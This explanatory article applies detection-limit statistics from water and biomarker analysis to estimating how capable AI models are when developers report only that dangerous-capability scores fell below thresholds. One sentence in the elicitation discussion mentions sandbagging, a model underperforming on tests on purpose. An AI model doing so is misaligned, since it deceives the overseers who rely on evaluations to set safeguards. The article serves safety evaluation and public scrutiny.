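# Estimating an AI model's capability from below-threshold dangerous-capability results

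## What does a "below threshold" result report?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Companies that develop the most advanced models run many of these tests before a release and describe the results in a system card, a long technical document published alongside the model. For many dangers, readers mainly learn from the card that the model fell short of some threshold. This statement is called a below-threshold report, whether or not it includes the score. It leaves open how capable the model is, since a model that barely missed the threshold and one that came nowhere near it can receive the same verdict.

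Chemists who test water and soil have faced a similar gap for decades, because their instruments cannot reliably measure concentrations below a certain limit. They and biostatisticians have developed methods for estimating the values below it. Whether those methods can help estimate an AI model's capability depends first on what a below-threshold report contains, and these reports differ more than their shared wording suggests.

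### Thresholds in words and thresholds in numbers

The thresholds come from safety frameworks, documents in which developers set out in advance which abilities would call for stronger safeguards. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all have one, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body. The frameworks describe their capability thresholds in words, usually by what people could do with the model's help. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is an example. A model reaches it if it can stand in for the scarce human expertise that now limits the development of new chemical and biological weapons, so that a well-funded team could get from design to dissemination without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. (The lower level, CB-1, concerns known weapons and people with basic technical training.)

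Nobody can directly test whether a model has reached a capability threshold, so developers test related, less dangerous skills. For some of those tests, they pick a score threshold, which they treat as a sign that a model has reached the capability threshold. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 108 open-ended questions about laboratory protocols that have gone wrong. OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs take it and set the score threshold at their 80th percentile, 54%. GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, scored 41.36%.

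That result did not put Astra below the capability threshold. OpenAI runs four tests for the level it calls High in biology and chemistry, and Astra scored above the line on the other three, so OpenAI treats the model as High. A model can also score high and still be judged below a threshold. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model passed a mark for notable capability on both automated tests relevant to CB-2. On one of them, the mark was the 75th percentile of 57 human participants. Anthropic still judged the model to be below CB-2. A low score is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a "below" verdict, so estimating a model's score is not the same as estimating its verdict.

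### From capability to verdict

Between what a model can do and what the public reads there are three steps, and information drops out at each.

The first step is from a model's capability to its performance on a test. Performance depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's best work. Weak elicitation lowers the result without changing the capability. OpenAI therefore describes its evaluations as a lower bound and says that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs, or different software around the model might raise the result. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

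Outsiders can find it hard to judge how far a model fell below a threshold. One of Anthropic's two CB-2 tests asks for predictions about unfamiliar RNA sequences and for new designs. Human participants had two to three hours, while Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, compares the cost of the two budgets and estimates that the humans had 2 to 10 times the resources. Anthropic also ran a version with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight earlier attempts to study, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every metric. The earlier attempts may explain the improvement just as well as the larger budget does, so the concern that the smaller budget held the model back is reasonable but unproven.

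A score can also overstate capability, so "lower bound" is not strictly accurate. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser engine into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that exposure to those old flaws inflated the score. In dangerous-capability testing, overestimates are probably rarer than underestimates.

Performance is then converted to a score, and the scoring rule can determine whether a model falls above or below the threshold. Safety training leads models to refuse some of the questions in these tests. On a 60-question test of hands-on biological knowledge with a threshold of 80%, OpenAI gives Astra 63.33% if refusals get no credit and 90.00% if every refusal counts as a success. A reader who saw only the first figure would misunderstand how OpenAI itself interprets the result. The score also measures only a proxy for the dangerous capability.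 Both OpenAI and Anthropic ask models to predict which variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. A weapon designer might want this skill, but it is far from enough to design a weapon. Anthropic calls its version "necessary but insufficient" as an early indicator.

The last step, from scores to verdict, discards the most information. Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 on the gene-therapy virus and 11.27% against 90% on a test of designing DNA sequences, and both results are reported as "below". The verdict also hides differences between models. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 placed that model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic then reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5, and again on Mythos 5.1.

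In November it did so again, for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes one of the results behind that judgment. Teams had used the model to write research plans, and graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for another recent Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for both novel weapons and the automation of AI research, so two "below" verdicts issued months apart may not use the same standard.

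### Three kinds of report

Some below-threshold reports lose almost no information in that last step, because the developer publishes the score with the threshold. OpenAI does this for the four tests it now uses for Critical, the level above High, in biology. The scores below are Astra's best, from either its ordinary version or one meant to help with any request.

| Test | Astra's score | Score threshold |
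|---|---|---|
| Assembly of gene-therapy virus variants (rank correlation) | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Effect of mutations on a human protein (R²) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells (composite score) | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (prediction error, lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

This table gives all the scores, so the reader doesn't have to estimate any. The relation between the scores and the capability is still uncertain, and so are the thresholds. For three of the four thresholds, OpenAI writes that "setting an indicative threshold for this task is difficult", and it settled on its numbers after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

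Other reports lack a usable number, sometimes because they give a score without the threshold. OpenAI found Astra to be below High in AI self-improvement, the category for models that could speed up AI research. One of the tests in this category consists of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41. OpenAI states that this is below its threshold, but the text of the card does not give the threshold, so Astra may have missed it by anywhere from one bug to nine. The text gives no score thresholds for the other four tests in the category either.

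The CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1 has a different gap, because Anthropic does not say what pattern of expert ratings would have changed it. Anthropic publishes many numbers, but it based the verdict mainly on the judgment of experts who worked with the model. They found that it rarely had new ideas, went along with weak plans and made errors that only a specialist would catch. They also rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet given a model a 4.

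The numbers are also noisy because there are so few raters. Of three chemistry experts, two considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it a 0. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* endorses Anthropic's conclusion but objects that it relies too heavily on a group of possibly fewer than ten people. There may be no single hidden score to recover here, so an estimator would have to estimate something vaguer, such as the rating a larger panel would have given.

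Anthropic's verdict on automated AI research involves both problems. The company believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on CoBench, an internal test of diagnosing engineering problems, and it reports a lower score for Mythos 5.1. But it did not run its older task-based tests. Recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. Instead, it relies on staff experience with the model and on internal measures of research speed, many of which it redacts from the public version of its risk report.

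Some results are floor scores, at or near the lowest value a test can give. Astra scored 0.0% on a test of picking out which of five similar proteins binds to a target, against a threshold of 30%. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.6%, and OpenAI is retiring the test, so the zero may not simply mean that Astra lacks the ability. The security company Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, found that it solved none of the seven hardest challenges in a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI still rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity, so a model can get a floor score on one part of a test and be judged above the threshold overall.

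### The water sample

Suppose a laboratory tests a water sample for a solvent, using an instrument with a detection limit of 1 microgram per litre. Below that level, the solvent's signal does not stand out from the instrument's background noise, so the laboratory writes "below 1 microgram per litre". Statisticians call such a value left-censored. If *x* is the true concentration, the laboratory knows that 0 ≤ *x* < 1 but not where in that interval *x* lies. This is still more information than a lost sample would provide, because it rules out every concentration from 1 upwards. With enough other samples, a statistician can often infer a good deal about the values below the limit.

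If a developer announces only that an AI model is below a score threshold of 54%, readers can tell only that the score lies between 0 and 54%. This resembles a laboratory result reported as below the detection limit, except that the score threshold doesn't limit what the test can measure. A test that can return 41.36% can do so wherever the threshold is set. A closer parallel is a laboratory that measures 6 micrograms of a substance per litre of water, compares this with a legal limit of 10, and certifies only that the water is below 10. The customer learns only the range, although the laboratory has the exact measurement on file.

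That difference changes the problem in two ways. First, the developer could publish the withheld score, which would be better than any outside estimate. Second, whether a score is published may depend on the score itself. A detection limit is set before the sample arrives, but a developer has a stake in the result and usually sees the score before deciding what to publish. There can be innocent reasons for withholding it, since a detailed result on a weapons test might help a reader who intends harm. Even so, the methods for water samples don't account for such choices unless someone adds them to the model.

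Only the floor score resembles the laboratory's case. When Astra fails all seven of Irregular's hardest challenges, neither the public nor OpenAI and Irregular can tell from the score how far it was from solving one. Like the laboratory's instrument, the test can't distinguish between values this low. The likeness is only partial, because the laboratory measures the concentration it wants to know, while a test score also depends on elicitation and scoring.

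No one appears to have published an attempt to apply the chemists' and biostatisticians' estimators to dangerous-capability results. How much someone outside the company could learn about a model's capability this way depends on which hidden values the methods can recover, what other information they need, and how reliable the estimates remain if the developer chose the tests or the model performed below its ability.

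## How do statisticians estimate values below a detection limit?

To estimate more than a range, statisticians use a group of results, some of them numerical and the rest known only to lie below the limit. The numerical results show the upper part of the distribution, and the count of the others gives the size of the lower part. The data do not show how values are spread below the limit, so each method either makes an assumption about the spread or leaves it open.

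In an invented example, ten AI models take the same test, and their developers publish a score only if it reaches 0.60. Four scores are public: 0.62, 0.68, 0.75 and 0.84. The other six are reported only as "below 0.60". The average for all ten models would be 0.29 if the six hidden scores were all 0, and just under 0.65 if they were all just under 0.60.

### Substituting a fixed value

The simplest method replaces every hidden value with the same number, usually half the limit. Here, the six hidden scores each become 0.30, and the average for the ten models is 0.47. *Multiple linear regression modeling with values below a lower limit of quantification* points out that using half the limit amounts to assuming that the hidden values are spread evenly between zero and the limit. Even if that is true, six identical scores will understate how much the models differ.

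Substitution has another problem with AI tests, because the substituted score rises if the developer raises its threshold, even though the model has not changed. The errors can also be large. Half the threshold would have been 0.30 on the gene-therapy virus test, where GPT-6 Astra's published score was 0.528, and 45% on the DNA-design test, where it was 11.27%.

The US Geological Survey has warned against substitution for decades. Its Branch of Systems Analysis (1990) demonstrated the problem with two simulated groups of 20 and 22 measurements. On the full data, a t-test (a standard test of whether two averages differ) gave a p-value of 0.04, just under the usual 0.05 cut-off for calling a difference real. The branch then set a detection limit of 1 and hid all values below it, which removed 14 from the first group and 5 from the second. Replacing the hidden values with zero gave a p-value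 of 0.01, half the limit gave 0.03, and the limit itself gave 0.19. An analyst could therefore find a difference or fail to find one, depending on an arbitrary choice of substitute. A test that used only the order of the values, with all the hidden ones tied for lowest, gave 0.002, close to the 0.003 it gave on the full data.

Substitution is easier to defend when the analyst does it twice, once with zeros to get a lower bound and once with the detection limits to get an upper bound. The European Food Safety Authority does this in its *Updated Scientific Opinion on the risks for animal and human health* from phomopsins, a group of toxins found in food and animal feed. For the ten models, this would give a range of 0.29 to 0.65, and the analyst would not have to choose a value within it.

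### Fitting a whole distribution

Maximum likelihood replaces the fixed value with a curve. The analyst picks a family of distributions, such as the normal (the bell curve), and looks for the member of that family under which the observed data would have been most probable. Test scores and concentrations are often lopsided, so analysts commonly fit the curve to their logarithms. Let $y_i$ be the logarithm of a reported score and $c$ the logarithm of the limit. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the likelihood is

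$$L(\mu,\sigma)=\prod_{i\ \text{reported}}\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{y_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\;\times\prod_{j\ \text{hidden}}\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of that point. Each reported score contributes the height of the curve at its own value. A hidden score has no known value, so it contributes the total probability of landing below the limit. In the ten-model example the second product is just $\Phi((c-\mu)/\sigma)$ multiplied by itself six times.

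The likelihood is highest at about $\mu=-0.563$ and $\sigma=0.233$. Converted back from logarithms, this gives an average score of 0.59.

The Tobit model extends the same likelihood to regression by giving each case its own mean, for example $\mu_i=\gamma_0+\gamma_1 x_i$, where $x_i$ might be the amount of computation used to train model $i$. The analyst estimates $\gamma_0$, $\gamma_1$ and $\sigma$ together, and the hidden scores help determine the slope $\gamma_1$.

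Both versions rest on the assumption that the hidden scores form the lower part of the same bell curve as the reported scores. If three of the six hidden models had some ability and the other three could not do the task at all, the true distribution would have two humps, and no one could tell from the four published scores.

The Branch of Systems Analysis says the most important consideration for these methods is how well the assumed distribution fits the data. It also warns that with 5, 10 or 15 observations, the estimates can be badly biased and imprecise even when the assumption is correct. With 25 or 50 observations, maximum likelihood estimated medians and other percentiles very well, but averages less well. One reason is that an average depends heavily on the largest values, where the fitted curve may be wrong. Another is that averaging logarithms and converting back does not give the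 average of the original values. For example, the average of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 is 2,222.2, but the average of their base-10 logarithms is 2, which converts back to 100. Corrections exist, and the 0.59 above includes one, but they also depend on the assumed curve.

### Turning survival analysis around

The Kaplan-Meier estimator doesn't assume that the data follow a distribution of any particular shape. It comes from medical statistics, where some patients are still alive at the end of a study, so researchers know only that their survival times exceed some number. Measurements below a detection limit are known only to be less than some number, so statisticians reverse the method and count down from the highest value.

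At each reported value, the estimator multiplies by the share of the remaining cases that lie lower. R Documentation's *Plotting Positions for Type I Censored Data*, the manual page for a widely used statistics function, gives the formula as

$$\hat F(x_{(i)})=\prod_{j>i,\ j\ \text{reported}}\frac{n_j-d_j}{n_j}$$

where $\hat F(x)$ is the estimated share of cases at or below $x$, $n_j$ is the number of cases at or below the $j$th value and $d_j$ is the number exactly equal to it. For the ten models, all lie at or below 0.84. Nine-tenths lie at or below 0.75, then $\frac{9}{10}\times\frac{8}{9}=0.8$ at or below 0.68, and 0.7 at or below 0.62. After that, 0.6 of the distribution is left over and there are no more numbers to place it on.

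This accurately describes what the scores show and supports statements such as "the median is below 0.60", but calculating an average requires deciding where to put the remaining 60%. The usual convention puts it at the limit. *Attempt of Bayesian Estimation from Left-censored Data*, a study of chromium in mineral water, notes that with only one limit, the Kaplan-Meier average therefore equals the average from substituting the limit for every hidden value. For the ten models, that average is 0.65, the highest consistent with the data.

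### Regression on order statistics

Regression on order statistics (ROS) keeps the reported values as they are and uses an assumed distribution to estimate only those below the detection limit. Lee and Helsel (2005), in *Statistical analysis of water-quality data containing multiple detection limits*, describe it as one of the most reliable methods for summarising such data.

The first step is to give each of the ten scores a plotting position, an estimate of the share of the distribution below it. Four scores are at or above 0.60, so the reported scores get positions in the top 40% of the distribution and the hidden scores get positions in the bottom 60%. The positions are evenly spaced within each part. The $r$th lowest reported score gets $0.6+0.4\times r/5$, so the four reported positions are 0.68, 0.76, 0.84 and 0.92. The $r$th lowest hidden score gets $0.6\times r/7$.

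Next, the analyst converts each position to a normal quantile, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, for instance, and 92% to the left of 1.41. If the logarithms of the scores really follow a bell curve, a plot of them against these quantiles will be close to a straight line. The analyst fits the line to the four reported scores alone and gets

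$$\ln(\text{score})=-0.619+0.322\times\text{quantile}$$

The last step is to read the hidden scores off the line. The lowest has a quantile of −1.37, so its logarithm is about −1.06 and its score is about 0.35. The table shows all ten and a second version of the calculation.

| Rank | Plotting position | Normal quantile | Score, using logarithms | Score, using logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hidden) | 0.086 | −1.37 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
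| 2 (hidden) | 0.171 | −0.95 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 3 (hidden) | 0.257 | −0.65 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 4 (hidden) | 0.343 | −0.40 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 5 (hidden) | 0.429 | −0.18 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 6 (hidden) | 0.514 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.41 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With logarithms, the average of all ten scores is 0.56, higher than the 0.47 from half-limit substitution. ROS avoids the problem with averages of logarithms because it converts each filled-in score back from its logarithm before averaging.

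The second version replaces the logarithm with the logit, $\ln(s/(1-s))$ for a score $s$. The standard R software uses logarithms by default, but the user can choose another transformation, as Lee and Helsel explain in the manual page *Regression on Order Statistics*. Logarithms suit concentrations, which can't fall below zero and have no obvious upper limit. A test score also can't exceed 1, yet the line fitted to the logarithms implies that nearly 3% of models would score above 1. Logits prevent this, and they also lower the average to 0.48 and the lowest hidden score from 0.35 to 0.14.

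Both lines fit the four published scores almost perfectly, so the scores can't be used to tell which version is right. The line explains 99.4% of the variation in the logarithms and 99.8% of the variation in the logits. The two shapes differ mainly below 0.60, where there are no data to compare them with. Logits are the more sensible choice for a proportion because they keep the estimates between 0 and 1, but that reason doesn't come from the data, and many other shapes also stay in that range.

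| Method | Average of the ten models |
|---|---|
| Substituting zero | 0.29 |
| Substituting half the limit | 0.47 |
| ROS with logits | 0.48 |
| Maximum likelihood with logits | 0.55 |
| ROS with logarithms | 0.56 |
| Maximum likelihood with logarithms | 0.59 |
| Kaplan-Meier, or substituting the limit | 0.65 |

ROS with logits gives nearly the same result here as half-limit substitution, but only by coincidence. The two results would differ more with a different limit or different reported scores.

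The hidden scores in the ROS table are estimates for ranks, not for particular models. The value 0.35 is an estimate for whichever of the six models did worst, but the calculation doesn't identify that model. R Documentation notes that values below the same limit get distinct ranks "even though there is no way to distinguish between them". The six scores can be matched to the six models in 720 ways, all of which fit the data equally well. Without other information about a particular hidden model, the best available estimate of its score is the average of the six filled-in scores, 0.45 with logarithms or 0.31 with logits, which is the same for all six models.

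### Several limits at once

A data set often contains several detection limits because laboratories replace old instruments and pool their data. AI results would too if one developer reported "below 0.60" on a test and another reported "below 0.40". Helsel and Cohn (1988), in *Estimation of descriptive statistics for multiply censored water quality data*, extended the methods to data with several limits. They found that values below a limit often carry "nearly as much information" about the distribution as exact measurements would have.

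One of the examples from the Branch of Systems Analysis has twelve samples. Three are "below 1", three are "below 10", and the others measure 5, 7, 8, 12, 16 and 25. A sample marked "below 10" could be higher or lower than the one measuring 5. The ROS calculation starts from the highest limit. Three of the twelve samples are at 10 or above, so it places 25% of the distribution there. To divide the other 75%, it uses the six samples below 10 whose position relative to 1 is known. Three are below 1 and three are between 1 and 10, so it places half of the 75% in each range. In effect, the calculation assumes that the samples marked "below 10" resemble the other samples below 10. That assumption would be wrong if the instrument with the limit of 10 had been used mainly on cleaner water.

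The method then fits a line and fills in the hidden values as before, and the average comes to 7.8. But it assigns impossible values of 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2 to the three samples known to be below 1. This example shows why the Branch of Systems Analysis cautions that the filled-in values are for collective use and are not estimates for specific samples.

Different methods can also give very different estimates from the same real data. The memorandum includes a set of 56 silver measurements, 34 of them reported only as below one of 12 different detection limits. The estimated average was 12.5 with ROS and 4.8 with maximum likelihood. The estimated medians were closer, at 0.24 with ROS and 0.34 with maximum likelihood. The averages differ more because they depend heavily on a few very high values, which ROS uses as measured and maximum likelihood replaces with a fitted curve. In the simulations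 that the memorandum reviews, ROS was better for estimating averages and maximum likelihood was better for percentiles.

### Checking the methods against known values

Simulations can't show which assumed shape is right for real data, because whoever writes the simulation picks the shape. Antweiler and Taylor (2008), in *Evaluation of Statistical Treatments of Left-Censored Environmental Data*, avoided this problem by using measurements from their laboratory at the US Geological Survey, which had analysed about 5,000 samples of water, sediment, plants and animal tissue with two instruments. One instrument's detection limits were 10 to 10,000 times lower than the other's, so it could measure the values that the less sensitive instrument couldn't detect.

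This gave them 44 data sets, with 34 to 841 samples each and between 13.7% and 94.5% of the values hidden. They tried nine treatments on every set and compared the estimated average, median, quartiles and spread with the true ones. In the 32 sets with less than 70% of the values hidden, the treatments came within 5% of the true average this often:

| Treatment | Share of data sets within 5% of the true average |
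|---|---|
| Kaplan-Meier | 78% |
| Half the limit | 72% |
| ROS | 63% |
| Maximum likelihood on logarithms | 44% |

Half-limit substitution did much better here than the Geological Survey's earlier advice would suggest. It was the best treatment for one dataset, which had 821 measurements of vanadium in Californian rivers with 32% of the values hidden. Antweiler and Taylor still don't recommend it for general use, because its success depends on how the laboratory hides values. Some laboratories with a detection limit of 1 cautiously report a reading of 0.8 as "below 2." Substituting half of 2 then means substituting the full detection limit, which was one of the worst treatments in the study. A developer that sets a cautious score threshold would shift the substituted scores in a similar way.

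Kaplan-Meier's first place in the table does not carry over to a group of AI models that share a single threshold. Detection limits in the 44 data sets changed from run to run, so each data set had several. Kaplan-Meier could therefore spread some of the hidden values over the reported values below the higher limits. The ten-model example has one limit and no reported values below it, so Kaplan-Meier gives the same average as substituting the limit.

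The study also found that having laboratories release the instrument's raw readings below the detection limit did no better than ROS. Those readings are mostly noise, but among test scores only those near the floor have a similar problem, so the finding doesn't count against asking developers for their hidden scores.

In the 12 data sets with more than 70% of values hidden, errors were large in both directions, and Antweiler and Taylor concluded that no treatment gave good estimates of anything except perhaps the standard deviation. Software often allows a higher percentage. Lee and Helsel describe ROS as applicable with up to 80% of the values hidden, and the Geological Survey's 1990 program gave estimates up to 85%. The ROS function in statsmodels, a Python statistics library, also stops using ROS at 80%, or when there are fewer than two reported values, and instead substitutes half the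 detection limit for the hidden values. A user who has not read the documentation may mistake the result for a ROS estimate.

Six of the ten models in the example have hidden scores, and that 60% share is under 70%. But the smallest data set in the study had 34 samples, and a line fitted to four points is much less certain than one fitted to twenty. If only two of the ten models had reached 0.60, the hidden share would be 80%, and the evidence for trusting any of these averages would no longer apply. A test of a rare and dangerous ability that only the newest models have could easily produce data like that. If no model reaches the threshold, there are no points to fit a line to.

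Comparing two groups is harder than describing one. In a second paper with the same title, Antweiler (2015) used 550 data sets with known values to test methods for deciding whether two groups come from the same distribution. No method was reliable when more than 40% of each group was below the detection limit. An analyst comparing the capabilities of two companies' models would therefore reach this limit before the 70% limit for estimating averages.

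### Regression without an assumed shape

Much of the difficulty comes from assuming a distribution for the data, and some recent work tries to avoid this. In *Semiparametric rank-based regression models as robust alternatives to parametric mean-based counterparts*, Xu, Tu and colleagues (2025) study a form of regression that uses the order of the errors without specifying their distribution. For data below a detection limit, the analyst flips the sign of the logarithms so that "below" becomes "above", as in the Kaplan-Meier method.

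In the paper's simulations with 60% of the values hidden, the rank-based method estimated a slope of 0.502 when the true value was 0.5. The Tobit model estimated 0.936 when the true value was 1, an error of about 6%. With 10% or 30% hidden, Tobit's slope errors were under 2%. The comparison isn't quite fair because the two methods were estimating different coefficients. The paper's table also lists the variation in Tobit's estimates as 0.000, which is implausible for random data. The results are better evidence that rank-based slopes stay accurate when many values are hidden than they are of the size of the advantage over Tobit.

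The intercept, which sets the overall level, is harder to recover. Ranks don't determine it, so the analyst has to estimate it from the leftover errors, and Xu and colleagues warn that under heavy censoring this means extrapolating into the hidden tail. In one set of simulations they report an intercept almost 50% too large, but that figure seems to come from a sign error in the target value. The simulated errors followed a Weibull distribution. The average logarithm of a Weibull variable is below the logarithm of its scale, but the paper puts it above. With the sign corrected, the target is −1.19, and the estimates were between −1.19 and −1.20.

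For AI models, the slope would show how fast scores rise with something observable, such as training compute or the result of another test. Estimating a particular model's hidden score would also require the intercept.

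## Can a model's other test results fill in the missing one?

With results from only one test, the best estimate is the same for every model with a hidden score. But most models have taken dozens of other tests, and their results on those differ. Suppose a model does well on tests of biology, coding and reasoning, and models with similar results usually do well on a dangerous-capability test too. If the model's score on that test is reported only as "below 0.60", it is probably not far below 0.60. If the model does badly on all the other tests, its hidden score is probably much lower.

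Medical researchers face this problem with biomarkers, which are measurable signs of health or disease, such as the concentration of a protein in the blood. A laboratory often measures many biomarkers per patient, and some fall below a detection limit. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Biomarker Imputation and Estimation* (Barbehenn and Zhao, 2023) uses each patient's other measurements to estimate the ones below the limit.

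### Learning from the group

Bayesian estimation combines a measurement with a prior, a distribution that describes how common different true values are before anyone looks at a particular case. Choosing the prior is difficult, so empirical Bayes estimates it from the measurements of the whole group.

Suppose many AI models take a test, and their true abilities follow a bell curve with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Each score contains random error, also with a standard deviation of 0.1. A score of 0.7 is probably a little higher than the model's true ability, because models with a true ability of 0.6 are much more common than models with a true ability of 0.8. Ability and error vary equally here, so the best estimate is 0.6, halfway between the average and the score. Statisticians call this adjustment towards the group average "shrinkage".

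In g-modelling, the analyst uses the noisy scores to estimate g, the distribution of true abilities. The nonparametric version finds the g that makes the observed scores most probable, without requiring it to be a bell curve or any other shape. Regression on order statistics and the Tobit model both assume a shape, so this is an advantage when, for example, half the models have a skill and half lack it entirely. According to Greenshtein and Itskov (2014), in *Deconvolution, convex optimization, non-parametric empirical Bayes and treatment of non-response*, the first study of this approach appeared in 1956 and gave conditions under which the estimate approaches the true g as data accumulate.

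### Patients as models, biomarkers as tests

Barbehenn and Zhao use a table with a row for each patient and a column for each biomarker. For AI, the rows would be models and the columns tests. Each cell holds an interval from $L$ to $R$. If the laboratory measured the value, $L$ and $R$ both equal that value. If the value fell below a detection limit, $L$ is 0 and $R$ is the limit. If nobody ran a test on a model, the cell can hold an interval wide enough to include every possible score, which adds no information.

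The next step is to ask how well a row fits a candidate profile, meaning a complete list of true values with one for each column. For row $i$ and profile $t_k$, the fit is

$$P_{ik}=\prod_{j\ \text{measured}}\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{L_{ij}-t_{kj}}{\sigma}\right)\;\times\prod_{j\ \text{hidden}}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{R_{ij}-t_{kj}}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{L_{ij}-t_{kj}}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

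where $\sigma$ is the size of the measurement error. This is the Tobit likelihood again, with one factor per test and the profile's true values in place of a fitted average.

If $w_k$ is the share of the group with profile $t_k$, the estimate for row $i$ is the posterior mean, an average of the profiles that gives more weight to those that are common and fit well:

$$\hat\theta_i=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,P_{ik}\,t_k}{\sum_k w_k\,P_{ik}}$$

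The method allows any relationship between the true values in different columns, because each profile lists them together. But multiplying the factors assumes that the measurement errors on different tests are independent. That is reasonable for separate chemical assays but doubtful for AI models, because a team that elicits a model poorly will probably lower several of its scores at once.

The analyst also needs to know $\sigma$ or estimate it from at least two measurements of the same value. Developers often run a test several times, which shows how much the score varies by chance but not how much a better prompt would have raised it.

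### A small case

In a simple example, there are three equally common types of AI model. The weakest type has a true ability of 0.3 on a general test and 0.2 on a dangerous-capability test. The middle type has abilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the strongest has 0.8 and 0.7. The measurement error is 0.1 on both tests. A new model scores 0.75 on the general test, and its developer reports only that it scored below 0.60 on the dangerous-capability test.

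| Type (general, dangerous) | Fit to a general score of 0.75 | Chance of scoring below 0.60 on the dangerous test | Product | Probability of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2 | 0.0002 | 1.00 | 0.0002 | 0.01% |
| 0.6, 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 1.09 | 66% |
| 0.8, 0.7 | 3.52 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 34% |

The second column is the height of the bell curve at 0.75, so it can be more than 1. The last column is each product divided by the sum of all three products. The estimated dangerous ability is about 0.66 × 0.5 + 0.34 × 0.7, or 0.57.

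Without the general score, the estimate would be 0.37, because the weakest of the three types would then be the most likely. Without the dangerous-capability test, it would be 0.65, so the below-threshold report lowers the estimate by only 0.08.

The model's true ability is almost certainly either 0.5 or 0.7, and there is about a one-in-three chance that it is above the score threshold the model officially missed. For a safety decision, that probability is more useful than the average of 0.57, an ability that no type has.

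The estimate also depends heavily on which types exist. Suppose a fourth type is as common as the others and has abilities of 0.8 and 0.2, perhaps because its developers removed dangerous biology from the training data. The new model would probably belong to this type, and its estimated dangerous ability would fall from 0.57 to 0.32.

With enough models, an analyst could tell that something like the fourth type exists, because too many models with high general scores would be reported as "below". Measuring how weak that type is would be much harder. If its dangerous ability were 0.4 instead of 0.2, it would score below 0.60 about 98% of the time instead of nearly 100%, a difference too small to detect in most data sets. But the estimate for the new model would be 0.45 instead of 0.32.

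This is a general weakness of estimating g from coarse results. Greenshtein and Itskov note that when a measurement can take only a few values, more than one g may fit the data equally well, so the analyst can't rely on any one of them being right. If a test returns only "above" or "below", a g that puts every model at the same ability could fit the results perfectly.

### Finding the profiles

The small case took the types and their shares as given, but in practice the analyst has to estimate both. Barbehenn and Zhao represent g as a list of profiles, called support points, each with a weight. This need not worsen the fit, because by a theorem, for $n$ patients, some list of at most $n+1$ points fits the data as well as any distribution could.

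Once the support points are fixed, the analyst chooses the weights that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{k=1}^{m}w_k\,P_{ik}$$

with no weight below zero and a total of 1. Standard software can solve this reliably because the function has no false peaks.

Choosing the support points is harder. The ideal points would be the patients' true profiles, which nobody knows. A regular grid works for two or three biomarkers, but with 25 biomarkers and only ten values for each, it would need 10²⁵ points. Another common choice is the patients' measured profiles, but a hidden entry has no measurement. Substituting the middle of its interval can be very inaccurate, since a value known only to lie between 0 and 1,000 would be entered as 500.

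Barbehenn and Zhao's solution is to keep replacing the points:

1. Start with a rough set of profiles and fit their weights.
2. Estimate every patient's true values with the posterior mean.
3. Draw new profiles at random from the fitted g, and add random error to each, of the same size as the measurement error.
4. Fit the weights to the new profiles and repeat.

After 50 rounds, the procedure averages each patient's estimates over all the rounds. The added error makes the new profiles resemble the measurements the laboratory would have made without detection limits, and such measurements tend to be close to the true profiles. The paper calls the procedure heuristic, so it may not find the best points.

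### How accurate are the estimates?

To test the method, Barbehenn and Zhao started from real measurements of 34 bile acids in 198 patients, with no values missing, and took the logarithms. They ran 200 simulations for each setting. In each run, they picked 25 of the acids at random, simulated 1,000 patients with the same averages and relations between acids, added measurement error with a standard deviation of 1, and hid the lowest values of some of the acids.

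The table gives the average squared error on the hidden values. Half-minimum filling substitutes half of the lowest measured value. zCompositions, an established software package, fills in hidden values from the relative amounts of the different substances. The last column shows the new method with the patients' true profiles as its support points.

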